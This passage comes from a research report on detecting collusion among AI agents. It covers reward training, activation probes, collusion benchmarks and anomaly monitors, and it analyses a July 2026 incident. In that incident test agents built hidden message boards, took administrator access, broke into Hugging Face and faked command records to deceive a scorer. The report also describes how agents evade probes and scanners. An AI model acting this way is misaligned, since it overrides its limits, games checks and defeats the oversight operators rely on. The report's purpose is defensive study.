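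Keeping old monitors to protect against cycling raises the false-alarm rate. If the operator runs eight versions, each with a 1% rate, and investigates whenever any of them raises an alarm, it could flag up to 8% of honest episodes. To keep the overall rate at 1%, it would have to give each version a much stricter threshold, and each would then catch fewer colluders.

### Training the agents instead of the monitor

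An operator could instead use the monitor's score to train the agents it deploys, but this rewards them for whatever the monitor misses and can teach them to hide, as it did in Mathew and colleagues' experiments. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also trained the agents, with a reward that depends on a check they can't influence by making their messages look more innocent.

Luo and colleagues had two agents each complete a task and then review the other's work, over ten episodes. An agent may accept the other's work only after receiving the complete log of how it was done. In the main test the log is too long to send, so the only correct verdict is to reject. But the feedback rewards verdicts that match whether the work was right. If the work is right with probability p, accepting without the log earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The agents were right about 87%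 of the time, so breaking the rule earned about 8.7 points and following it about 1.3. Over several episodes, the agents justified dropping the rule in their private notes and began approving each other's work without the log. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents do this.

A larger penalty for approving bad work is not a reliable fix. In Luo and colleagues' analysis, where a correct verdict earns 1 point, the extra penalty for approving faulty work has to exceed

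(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

before rejecting becomes the better choice. That is about 11 points when p is 0.87 and 196 when p is 0.99. The more competent the agents, the harder it is to deter them this way.

PROVE (Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence) rewards verdicts according to the evidence behind them. A program checks whether the full log arrived. If it didn't, accepting the work scores −1 and rejecting it scores 0, whether or not the work was right. If it did, a correct verdict scores +1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that rejects everything doesn't get the highest reward. PROVE also rewards the agents for doing their own tasks correctly, because an earlier version without this reward made them worse at those tasks.

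Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. On ten new sequences of tasks, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, and the agents' success rate at their own tasks hardly changed (87.0% to 86.5%). Collusion also stayed below 2% when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the limit on message length. When a trained agent worked with an untrained one that approved work freely, the trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with an untrained partner.

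The results come from one model in one environment, and the collusion involved no hidden code. Anyone who checked whether the log had arrived could see that the agents had broken the rule. PROVE's reward would not change if an agent sent the full log and also hid a message in its wording. The method removes the incentive to collude on decisions where a program can verify the evidence, such as approving code only after it passes its tests. The procurement platform could use PROVE to train its own purchasing agent to reject any bid without verified paperwork, but four suppliers with verified paperwork could still take turns winning.

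## Experiments with monitors that read model activations

A company that runs its own agents can record their models' activations, the numbers the models compute as they write. A colluding agent may keep its plan out of every message, but its model still has to represent the plan to act on it. Researchers have built detectors for such plans that score almost perfectly on tests of collusion. A later study found that these detectors mostly detect agents that have been told to collude, whether or not the agents comply.

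### From activations to a score

For each token it reads or writes, a language model computes a list of numbers at every layer. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each list. A probe turns such a list into a single score. Rose and colleagues trained theirs on colluding and honest agents from the same conversations. They rescaled every number to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight. An agent's score is

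s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where z is the list of rescaled activations and d the list of weights, scaled to length one. If there were only three numbers, an agent with activations (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) and weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) would score 0.72 + 0 + 0.64 = 1.36. A higher score means that the agent's internal state looks more like the colluders' in the training data.

The probe reads the activations at the last token of an agent's message. By then the model has processed its instructions, the conversation and its own reply, and any of these could have produced the pattern the probe detects. Training only ensures that the probe finds some difference between the two groups of agents, which may not be the decision to collude.

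### Testing for an unknown group

HELIOS is Rose and colleagues' framework for combining one score per agent into a verdict on the whole group. It has to work without knowing which agents collude, so it uses the *generalised likelihood ratio*,

Λ = max p_G(X | G, θ) / max p₀(X | θ₀).

Here X is the set of scores, G is a possible colluding group, and θ and θ₀ are unknown details such as how much collusion raises a score. The numerator is the probability of the scores under the best-fitting explanation in which some group colludes, and the denominator is their probability under the best-fitting explanation in which nobody does.

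Suppose that two of four agents collude and that scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The ratio Λ then depends only on the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest. Rose and colleagues call this difference S the *Deception Split*, and prove that ln Λ = S²/2σ². If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4 and σ is 1, then S is 2.0 and Λ is about 7.4. Even four honest agents would have an average split of about 1.3, because two of them always score higher than the other two, so a ratio of 7.4 is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems. The alarm threshold therefore has to be set using scores from honest groups.

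If collusion raises only one agent's score, the ratio depends only on the highest score, which Rose and colleagues call *Peak Suspicion*. Their other three methods are less closely tied to the theory. *Activation Alignment* measures how similar the agents' full lists of activations are, and the remaining two train a second classifier on the group's scores or activations.

The best method depends on how many agents show signs of collusion and how strong those signs are, so no test is known to be best for every group. For 20 agents with independent normal scores, and with each threshold set for 1% false alarms, the methods would catch the following shares of colluding groups.

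| Effect of collusion | Using the highest score | Using the sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's score rises by four standard deviations | 76% | 8% |
| Ten agents' scores rise by one standard deviation each | 11% | 46% |

A monitor that doesn't know the size of the group can try every size. For each size, Mohsin and Rahman take the difference between the suspects' average score and everyone else's and multiply it by √(k(n − k)/n), where k is the number of suspects and n the number of agents. They then take the highest result across all sizes. The most suspicious group of any given size is made up of the top scorers, so with 20 agents the monitor has to check only 19 of the more than one million possible groups.

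### Evidence over several rounds

Agents that talk for many rounds give the monitor more evidence, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. A monitor that ran a test with a 1% false-alarm rate in each of 100 independent rounds would flag an honest group at least once 63% of the time.

Rose and colleagues describe a method based on betting that avoids this problem. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets in every round that the agents are colluding, at odds that would be fair if they were honest. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the agents are honest, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. The monitor can therefore check the gambler's total after every round and raise an alarm if it reaches $100.

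To place the bets, the monitor calculates the probability p that an honest group would look at least as suspicious in that round. It then multiplies the gambler's money by

F(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / [p (ln p)²].

A round with p = 0.01 multiplies the money by 4.45, and an ordinary round with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. Three rounds in a row at p = 0.01 bring the gambler to $88, and a fourth triggers the alarm.

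The guarantee requires p to be accurate given everything in the earlier rounds. An honest agent with an unusual style might score high in every round, and a monitor that treated each high score as new evidence would soon flag it. Rose and colleagues left testing the method to future work.

Mohsin and Rahman tested a simpler live alarm, with its threshold set to trigger on about 1% of honest conversations. It caught 93% of collusion attempts before the discussion ended. It usually went off in the same round that the colluders received their instruction, which suggests it was detecting the instruction.

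### Results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether probes work on tasks unlike those they were trained on. The training data come from 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, in which four agents choose between two options. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver. In the colluding version, two members learn that a major donor favours the patient with the weaker claim and agree in a private channel to argue for that patient on medical grounds. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 colluding runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and showed signs of coordinating.

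They then applied the probes, without retraining, to seven other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations, news reporting and blackjack. In blackjack, one agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet high. The pair invented a new code before each of 20 games. In one game, a question meant the partner should sit out, and an enthusiastic remark meant it should bet $250. The codes didn't always work. The correlation between the partner's bets and the count averaged 0.42 and was above 0.5 in only 11 games.

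The table gives AUROCs for the best of the five methods on each set of tasks, and for the worst method on blackjack. GPT-OSS-20B's transfer score covers only three of the six tasks, because on the other three every attempt at collusion either ended in a refusal or failed Rose and colleagues' checks.

| Model | Best on the transfer tasks | Best on blackjack | Worst on blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
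| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 (three tasks) | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The blackjack results are impressive for probes trained only on committee data, but an operator has to pick a method before knowing which will work. On GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment reached 0.99, while Deception Split did worse than guessing. Still, Activation Alignment wouldn't be a safe default, since it scored 0.48 on the transfer tasks with Qwen3-32B.

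Detection is harder at the low false-alarm rates that an operator needs. On the transfer tasks, the best method for Llama caught 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. On blackjack it caught all of them, but with only 20 honest games, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best AUROC for Qwen3-32B fell to 0.64 on the transfer tasks but stayed at 1.00 on blackjack.

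Rose and colleagues gave language models the table talk to judge for comparison.

| Judge | Coded games flagged (of 20) | Honest games flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, told to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told the same | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told how card counters might signal | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples of committee collusion | 11 | 0 |
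| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples of coded blackjack | 20 | 0 |

Without a hint, neither judge could separate coded games from honest ones. The fairest comparison for the probes is the judge that was given committee examples, because the probes were trained on the same kind of data. That judge caught just over half the coded games and flagged no honest ones, so the text was more informative than the results without a hint suggested.

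### Collusion without an instruction

All the colluders in NARCBench had been told to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried their probes on a task similar to the one Luo and colleagues used for PROVE, in which two agents can approve each other's work without being able to check it. Nobody told the agents to do this, but at least one did in 229 of 480 episodes.

The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, the next best reached 0.64, and the other three performed no better than chance. Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate a security incident in which agents shared a solution on a message board, but only four agents in 1,152 runs did so, which was too few to measure much.

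Claude Sonnet 5 found only 2 episodes out of 229 in which an agent explicitly stated the coordination, either when justifying its verdict or when reflecting afterwards. Such collusion would be hard to catch by looking for a confession. It is also hard to be sure that the agents were colluding, and Rose and colleagues say that some may simply have shown poor judgement.

Mohsin and Rahman got different results on episodes released with the original version of this task. Their probe performed at chance (0.50), while a simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because those agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. The two teams studied different episodes and different parts of the text, so their results don't contradict each other. Both teams found that probes trained on instructed collusion transfer poorly to collusion that arises without instruction.

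### Three controls

One explanation for the poor transfer is that the probes had learned to recognise the instruction to collude, which only the colluders received in NARCBench's training data. To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the names and wording, gave all four agents the same final prompt, and checked that a probe could not separate one random half of the honest agents from the other. But the instruction was still in the colluders' system prompt, which the model had processed before it wrote anything, and the check on honest agents doesn't show what distinguishes them from colluders.

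Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark that reuses the 50 committee scenarios and adds a code-review task, for a total of 3,976 episodes. Most episodes use Qwen3-14B, and groups have three to eight agents. Besides colluders and ordinary honest agents, the benchmark includes non-colluding agents that resemble colluders in one respect.

The most important comparison group is the refusers. These agents receive the same instruction and invitation to a private channel as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to take part, and they then turn the others down. The published NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). It did little better at distinguishing colluders from agents that used a private channel honestly (0.60).

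Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers and other lookalikes among the honest examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained that extra sentence, so the probe could have been detecting differences in the prompt. To test this, they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. On code review and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so most of the signal, but not all of it, came from the instruction.

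The probe also flagged 59% of the episodes in which colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% of the episodes in which they acted on the instruction.

Another control is the timing of the monitor's judgement. NARCBench scores its committees after the vote, when the record already shows the result of any successful collusion. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule using no model, "flag the episode if anyone voted for the colluders' option", reached an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, the rule detects nothing and the AUROC of language-model judges drops from 0.97 to 0.67. A fair test should therefore take place before the outcome and include collusion attempts that later fail.

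The remaining control checks the comparison between probes and text monitors. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given data on which option each agent had supported in each round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. So the probe's large lead over text monitors isn't evidence that those monitors analyze text poorly, because most of the information available to the probe was missing from the public messages.

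### Detecting departures from normal

A monitor could avoid examples of collusion altogether and learn only what normal agents look like. AcMAS, from Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, averages the activations of agents that are known to be behaving normally. It measures how far another agent is from that average by

δ = 1 − ⟨h/‖h‖, μ⟩,

where h is the agent's activations, μ is the average after scaling every list to length one, and the angle brackets denote the sum of products that probes also use. An agent with δ above a threshold, 0.12 in the experiments, counts as compromised. About 50 normal runs are enough to calculate the average.

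AcMAS detected planted instructions, manipulated tool results and false memories with AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.995. Its false-alarm rates of 4% to 7% are far too high for settings where attacks are rare. In these attacks an outsider corrupts an agent, which is a different problem from agents that agree to collude.

The method still can't distinguish receiving an instruction from following it. The code for AcMAS isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step and tested it on their benchmark. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest agents with a private channel and 19% of ordinary honest agents. An agent that has just read a secret instruction is in an unusual state even if it refuses to follow it.

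When agents work in synchronised rounds, AcMAS also updates its average with agents it has judged normal. A patient attacker could, in principle, use this to shift the average gradually. Xu, Tan and colleagues consider such an attack difficult because every step would have to escape detection, but they did not test it.

### Decisions and implanted goals

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision to collude itself by giving agents the collusion instruction and telling them that joining was their own choice. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Both groups had the same prompt, so a probe trained to tell them apart could not rely on differences in the prompt.

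In the main benchmark, with the instruction removed from the context, this probe separated agents that colluded from agents that refused with an AUROC of 0.73. The better probe scored only 0.61 on the same test. The activations therefore contain some trace of the decision, but not enough for a useful alarm. Even the best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and its worst errors were false alarms on honest agents that had agreed to cooperate in private. Adding more training examples barely improved the results.

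In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies and another on honest coordinators' replies, with the colluders' instruction deleted from the training data. They then tested both copies in ten new scenarios where no prompt mentioned collusion. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time and the second never did. The probe that had relied heavily on the instruction separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995. It did almost as well (0.991) on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public.

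This shows that the probe responds to more than the words of an instruction. But when Mohsin and Rahman kept the threshold from the main benchmark, the probe also flagged 21% of the runs with the honest copy and 28% of those with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the collusive copy. Another possible explanation is that the probe detects a trace left by training on colluders' replies that has nothing to do with a goal.

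### What survives of the first result

Mohsin and Rahman reproduced NARCBench's perfect score on the committees from the released activations, so the dispute is about what the score means. They think probes detect an agent that holds a collusive goal and hasn't refused it, and that the decision to act is a smaller part of the signal. They tested each probe on scenarios and instruction wordings that were not in its training data, so it wasn't just matching phrases. A word-counting classifier with access to the agents' prompts caught 49% of attempts, compared with 86% for the probe.

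The signal is also related to the model's behavior. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction caused no comparable drop. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude.

A probe for collusive goals is clearly useful, but in fewer situations than the original scores suggest. An operator that can record activations can usually read the system prompts too, and doesn't need a probe to find an instruction there. The probe is more useful for detecting an instruction buried in a long document or inserted by an attacker, or a goal acquired in training. In these cases a positive result should prompt an investigation, because the probe might also flag an agent that read a planted instruction and ignored it.

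In the blackjack experiment, probes distinguished tables with instructed card counters from tables without them, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. This doesn't show that the probes detected players sending or reading coded messages, because nobody has published a version with players who know the code and refuse to use it.

Mohsin and Rahman's probe also partly transferred between tasks. Its AUROC was 0.994 when they moved it from committees to code review, and 0.966 in the other direction. The thresholds transferred less well, producing false-alarm rates of 2.5% and 4.0% against a target of 1%. An operator can correct the thresholds with honest examples from the new task, without any examples of collusion.

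### Agents that know about the probe

In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das and colleagues (2026) warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. Rose and colleagues report that NARCBench's probes still ranked agents about as well as before, but that recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

Both can happen because a warning may lower every agent's score. If all scores fall by one point, the agents' ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, but fewer colluders reach the old threshold. Mohsin and Rahman found this pattern in a similar test. Recall fell from 87% to 71% when they told all agents about the monitor, and to 55% when they also told colluders to evade it. False alarms also almost disappeared, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. An operator that tells its agents about the monitor should therefore set the threshold using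 honest agents that have been told the same thing.

These agents had only a prompt to help them evade the probe. Training is a more serious threat, because when Westphal and colleagues trained models to leak a secret, the models learned to evade two types of probe.

### Agents that exchange internal states

Agents can also send each other activations instead of text, and a transcript of the conversation would not contain these messages. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari et al., 2026) reports that one such system used 50% to 80% fewer tokens than agents that communicate in text and ran three to seven times faster, so companies have a practical reason to adopt the method.

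Kaur and colleagues' monitor, Verifiable Latent Alignments, records each internal message together with what the receiver does next. It then applies three checks in order. The first asks whether the message is unusual compared with harmless ones. The next asks whether it changed the receiver's behaviour in a harmful direction, using

S₂ = max(0, E_q[a] − E_p[a]) + 5 D(p‖q),

where a is the receiver's bid, p is the distribution of bids with the message delivered, and q is the distribution in a matched run, preferably one with the message blocked. Suppose a bidder would choose $100 or $110 with equal probability without the message, and $100 nine times in ten with it. The average bid falls by $4 and the relative entropy is 0.37 nats, so S₂ is about 5.8. The last check looks for internal features that are rare in harmless messages, mainly to help a person interpret the alarm.

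In simulated auctions where a cartel tried to keep bids low, the three checks together had an average AUROC of 0.993 when both agents used the same model family and 0.854 when they used different ones. The comparison with a matched run contributed the most. In larger auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, it reached an AUROC of 1.00 by itself, while the check for unusual messages scored between 0.50 and 0.67.

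This approach has an advantage over a probe because it measures what a message does to its receiver. An instruction the receiver ignores would not affect the bids. But the monitor needs a matched run for every decision it checks, so a platform would have to run the receiver again without the message.

The test was also easier than a real case would be. The agents used a fixed code that the researchers had optimised in advance to produce low bids. The researchers also told the receiver, in its prompt, to expect a private message and work out the strategy behind it. The AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.854 cover collusion in plain text as well as through internal messages. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would develop such a code themselves, or whether the monitor would catch it if they did.

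### Who can read the activations

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* points out that developers have access to the activations of their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. This includes a company running its own team of agents and a developer testing a model before release. A company that rents a closed model can't run a probe on it, but the provider can.

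Organisations can rarely read the activations of each other's agents, and Kaur and colleagues expect that platforms may be able to influence outside agents only through prompts. In their auctions, prompts alone moved the receivers' bids 12% of the way back to normal. When half of the cartel's agents had their internal messages replaced and the rest received prompts, the bids moved 70% of the way back.

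A provider that rented models to several suppliers could compute a score for each agent, but it might not know which conversations belonged to the same auction. Mohsin and Rahman describe work by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

Methods such as Deception Split need only one number per agent, so providers could in principle send scores to the procurement platform without revealing their models. The platform would have to put scores from different models on a common scale using honest auctions. It would also have to trust the scores, and a supplier that ran its own model could report a falsely low one.

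## Observations of agents outside controlled tests

In most experiments so far, researchers planted a code or rewarded agents for finding one. In 2026, two groups of agents started communicating in ways nobody had planned. Agents in simulated towns developed phrases that human readers couldn't follow, and agents at OpenAI that were meant to be isolated left each other tens of thousands of messages on a shared server. Nobody has reported a message hidden inside innocent-looking text in either case.

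### Slang in simulated towns

Emergence AI, a New York company, builds simulated towns in which language-model agents hold jobs, remember earlier events, spend money and vote. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of agents end within hours, while agents in real use may run for weeks and change their behaviour over that time. A later run put 80 agents in eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth mixed models from several companies.

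The Guardian reported on 15 September 2026 that agents coined phrases and other agents picked them up without being taught, according to a summary in the essay *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

| Phrase | Where it appeared | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The ledger remembers" | Mistral agents | Others will check the record of what you do here |
| "Name-first" | Claude agents | Taking personal responsibility for a claim |
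| "Clean null" | OpenAI agents | A confirmed absence of any signal, which counts as evidence |
| "Cold read" | The mixed town | A check by someone with no stake in the result |

Agents used the first phrase more than 5,000 times and "cold read" 1,472 times. In the first days, human reviewers couldn't follow about 55% of messages from Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI agents, more than 40% from Claude agents and 20% from DeepSeek agents. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) puts the overall figure at up to half. Mistral agents produced the most repeated of these phrases, yet their messages stayed mostly readable, so a count of new phrases is a poor measure of how much human readers miss.

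Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*. He found a mixture of poetic language, technical language and ordinary metaphor. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, concluded that people can see everything agents write and still not understand it.

The agents' slang is a real problem for oversight, but it isn't concealment. One Claude agent described a document that had survived three independent reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The phrase is baffling until the reader learns what a cold read is, and then fairly clear. SmarterArticles concludes that the agents were compressing their language, much as GlossoGen's agents did. Agents in the towns also had reputations to lose, which gave them good reason to develop words for trust and checking.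 Quadir reports research at City St George's, University of London, showing that groups of language models can form shared conventions through interaction alone.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because an outsider reading a hospital's internal messages might fail to follow half of them too. A fairer test would give the reviewers the earlier conversation and a glossary, then measure how much they still couldn't follow. Outside researchers can't yet run this test because Emergence has published replays and configuration files but not the full transcripts.

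Slang could still help agents that are trying to hide something. If honest agents keep inventing phrases, one more odd phrase attracts no attention, and a monitor's estimate of the cover distribution quickly goes out of date.

### The July 2026 incident

The second case did much more damage. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they found they could leave messages there. OpenAI traced the practice to training runs in May.

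| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the server asking for a missing file | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly by using information in such notes | An internal team saw message-board activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
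| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | OpenAI investigated the outage and rebuilt the server |
| 8 July | Started new message boards on the rebuilt server | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face cut off their access and disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained further access to OpenAI's own systems | An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face |

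OpenAI gave researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing tasks they couldn't solve.

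This evidence is much stronger than the reports from the towns. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they could usually trace a message to the agent that wrote it. But they relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, and OpenAI redacted some details.

### Readable messages in an unexpected place

The messages were readable once found. Agents wrote ordinary notes in files in May and put abbreviated English into folder names in July. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", in which an agent asked for ideas because nothing in the target program used the output of the bug the agent had to exploit. The "zz" prefix, which looks like a code, put messages at the top of the list, where other agents would see them, because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical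 order. Wijk and colleagues think this is why agents added it.

About 87% of the 1.2 million entries on the board were fragments of files. Agents had mostly compressed these files and converted them to text using a standard format that anyone can reverse. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. Only 28 of those had a file type that indicates encryption. OpenAI also describes an agent that encrypted a stolen archive before posting it publicly.

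Agents also used cryptography to prove who they were. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents posted public keys and signed 429 messages in total. Signatures don't hide the text, but the agents set up the scheme within hours, using standard software and without being told to. This makes it more plausible that agents working unaided could carry out the cryptography in the hiding theorems, although they would still have to disguise the result as ordinary writing.

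Wijk and colleagues struggled to interpret many of the readable messages without the surrounding context, while other agents often seemed to understand them at once. The investigators suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This shared context could cause the sentinel test to indicate a code where there is none.

The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but they often reasoned about getting past automatic checks. When a scanner rejected a file because it contained a credential, one agent planned to disguise that part of the file. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked the record of a command, apparently as small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. They resorted to disguise when a check blocked them, and no check screened their posts to the message board. The incident is therefore weak evidence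 of how they would have written if a monitor had been reading and blocking their messages.

Training had probably encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. In one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI now plans to use reward models to discourage misaligned behaviour during training. This could teach agents to hide such behaviour, as it did in Mathew and colleagues' experiments.

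A code detector on the agents' official channels would have missed all 70,000 messages and files, because none of them passed through those channels. To counter agents that communicate in a hidden place, the defender needs to separate them, give each one its own credentials, and record who reads or writes anything they share. Once the defender finds the place, they may only need to read the messages. Separation doesn't work against a code in suppliers' bids, because the platform has to deliver the bids.

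Closing one hiding place may not help for long. Two days after OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents had made a new board using a different feature of the software. They also left messages elsewhere on the server and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI eventually removed the package server from that research environment.

Finding the messages is not enough either. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after an incident. Monitoring had found OpenAI's message boards twice by the end of June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand their significance. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is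 plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

### Why a lack of cases is weak evidence

There appears to be no public report of deployed agents hiding messages in ordinary-looking text without being told to. Such codes may be rare, or they may go unreported because nobody has detected them.

Suppose that agents at K companies use a hidden code, and that each code has a probability d of being discovered and made public. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of no reports is

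(1 − d)ᴷ.

If there were 50 such companies, each with a 1% chance of discovery, there would be about a 60% chance that nobody would hear of any case. Someone who initially considered "50 companies" and "none" equally likely should therefore raise the probability of "none" only to about 62% when no cases are reported. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the probability of no reports would fall to about 0.5%, and their absence would be strong evidence for "none". Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

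Selection also affects which kinds of cases become known. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server and broke into another company, and both events prompted people to investigate. Two suppliers that exchange two bits per auction cause no such disruption. We should therefore expect the first cases discovered to be large, careless and readable, even if most cases are small, careful and hard to read.

The investigation of the July incident had a similar limitation. The package server held about 20 million entries in the relevant area, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". With help from an OpenAI researcher, Wijk and colleagues examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication. This was a reasonable way to look for other readable messages, but it could not rule out well-hidden ones, which wouldn't look like communication either. Nothing suggests that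 the agents hid any there.

In another check, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that posted 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more, so their transcripts covered nearly all the agents that wrote on the board. But the check started from messages they had already recognised, so it couldn't show how many they had missed.

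### Records that would make silence informative

An operator that finds no codes can interpret that result only if it knows how often its monitor would catch one. It can find out by planting codes in some episodes without telling the people who review the alarms. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of the planted codes, and the operator then uses it to check 10,000 randomly chosen real auctions, investigates every alarm and confirms no codes. The operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 2,700 auctions contain a code as easy to catch as the planted ones. If the monitor catches another type of code only 5% of the time, the same result rules out only rates above about 1 in 170 for that type.

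Investigating every alarm takes a lot of work, since a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms in that sample. As in the base-rate example, an operator that ignored the alarms would learn almost nothing.

The sample also has to be random. The investigators' first transcripts, roughly 285 of them, came from a search for signs of intrusion and covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully faked commands until OpenAI gave them a much larger set. An operator that examines only suspicious-looking conversations will similarly miss codes hidden in conversations that look ordinary.

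Comparing the results of two search methods can give a rough estimate of how many hidden channels both have missed. If one method finds 40 channels, another finds 30, and 20 are found by both, the usual estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two methods have found 50 different channels, so about ten remain. The estimate assumes that the methods work independently and that every channel is equally easy to find. A good code could escape both methods, so the true number may be higher. In the July investigation, a search for deleted or edited messages uncovered a channel that the search for alternative channels had missed.

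An investigator can also check whether an agent used information it had no recorded way of getting. If a supplier's agent acts on a rival's private price, and that price appears nowhere in its instructions, documents or search results, the agent either guessed the price or received it some other way. The investigator doesn't need to recognise the hidden message, but does need a complete record of what each agent received, including what it read from shared storage.

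Most of the July transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computers had been reset. They also didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. In a test, the estimates had a median error of 12 seconds and a maximum error of about nine hours, which would make it hard to find a code that depended on timing. An operator should record exact times and the random seeds used to generate text, and keep the logs where agents can't change them.

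It should also keep a copy of the model that investigators can run safely. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model behind the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Without the model, nobody can measure the steganographic gap for a suspicious message.

A procurement platform can't collect most of these records from its suppliers, but it can log every bid and its arrival time, plant its own colluding agents in test auctions, and publish how many auctions it checked and what share of the planted codes it caught. If several platforms did this, a year without a confirmed case would put an upper limit on how common the tested kinds of code were.
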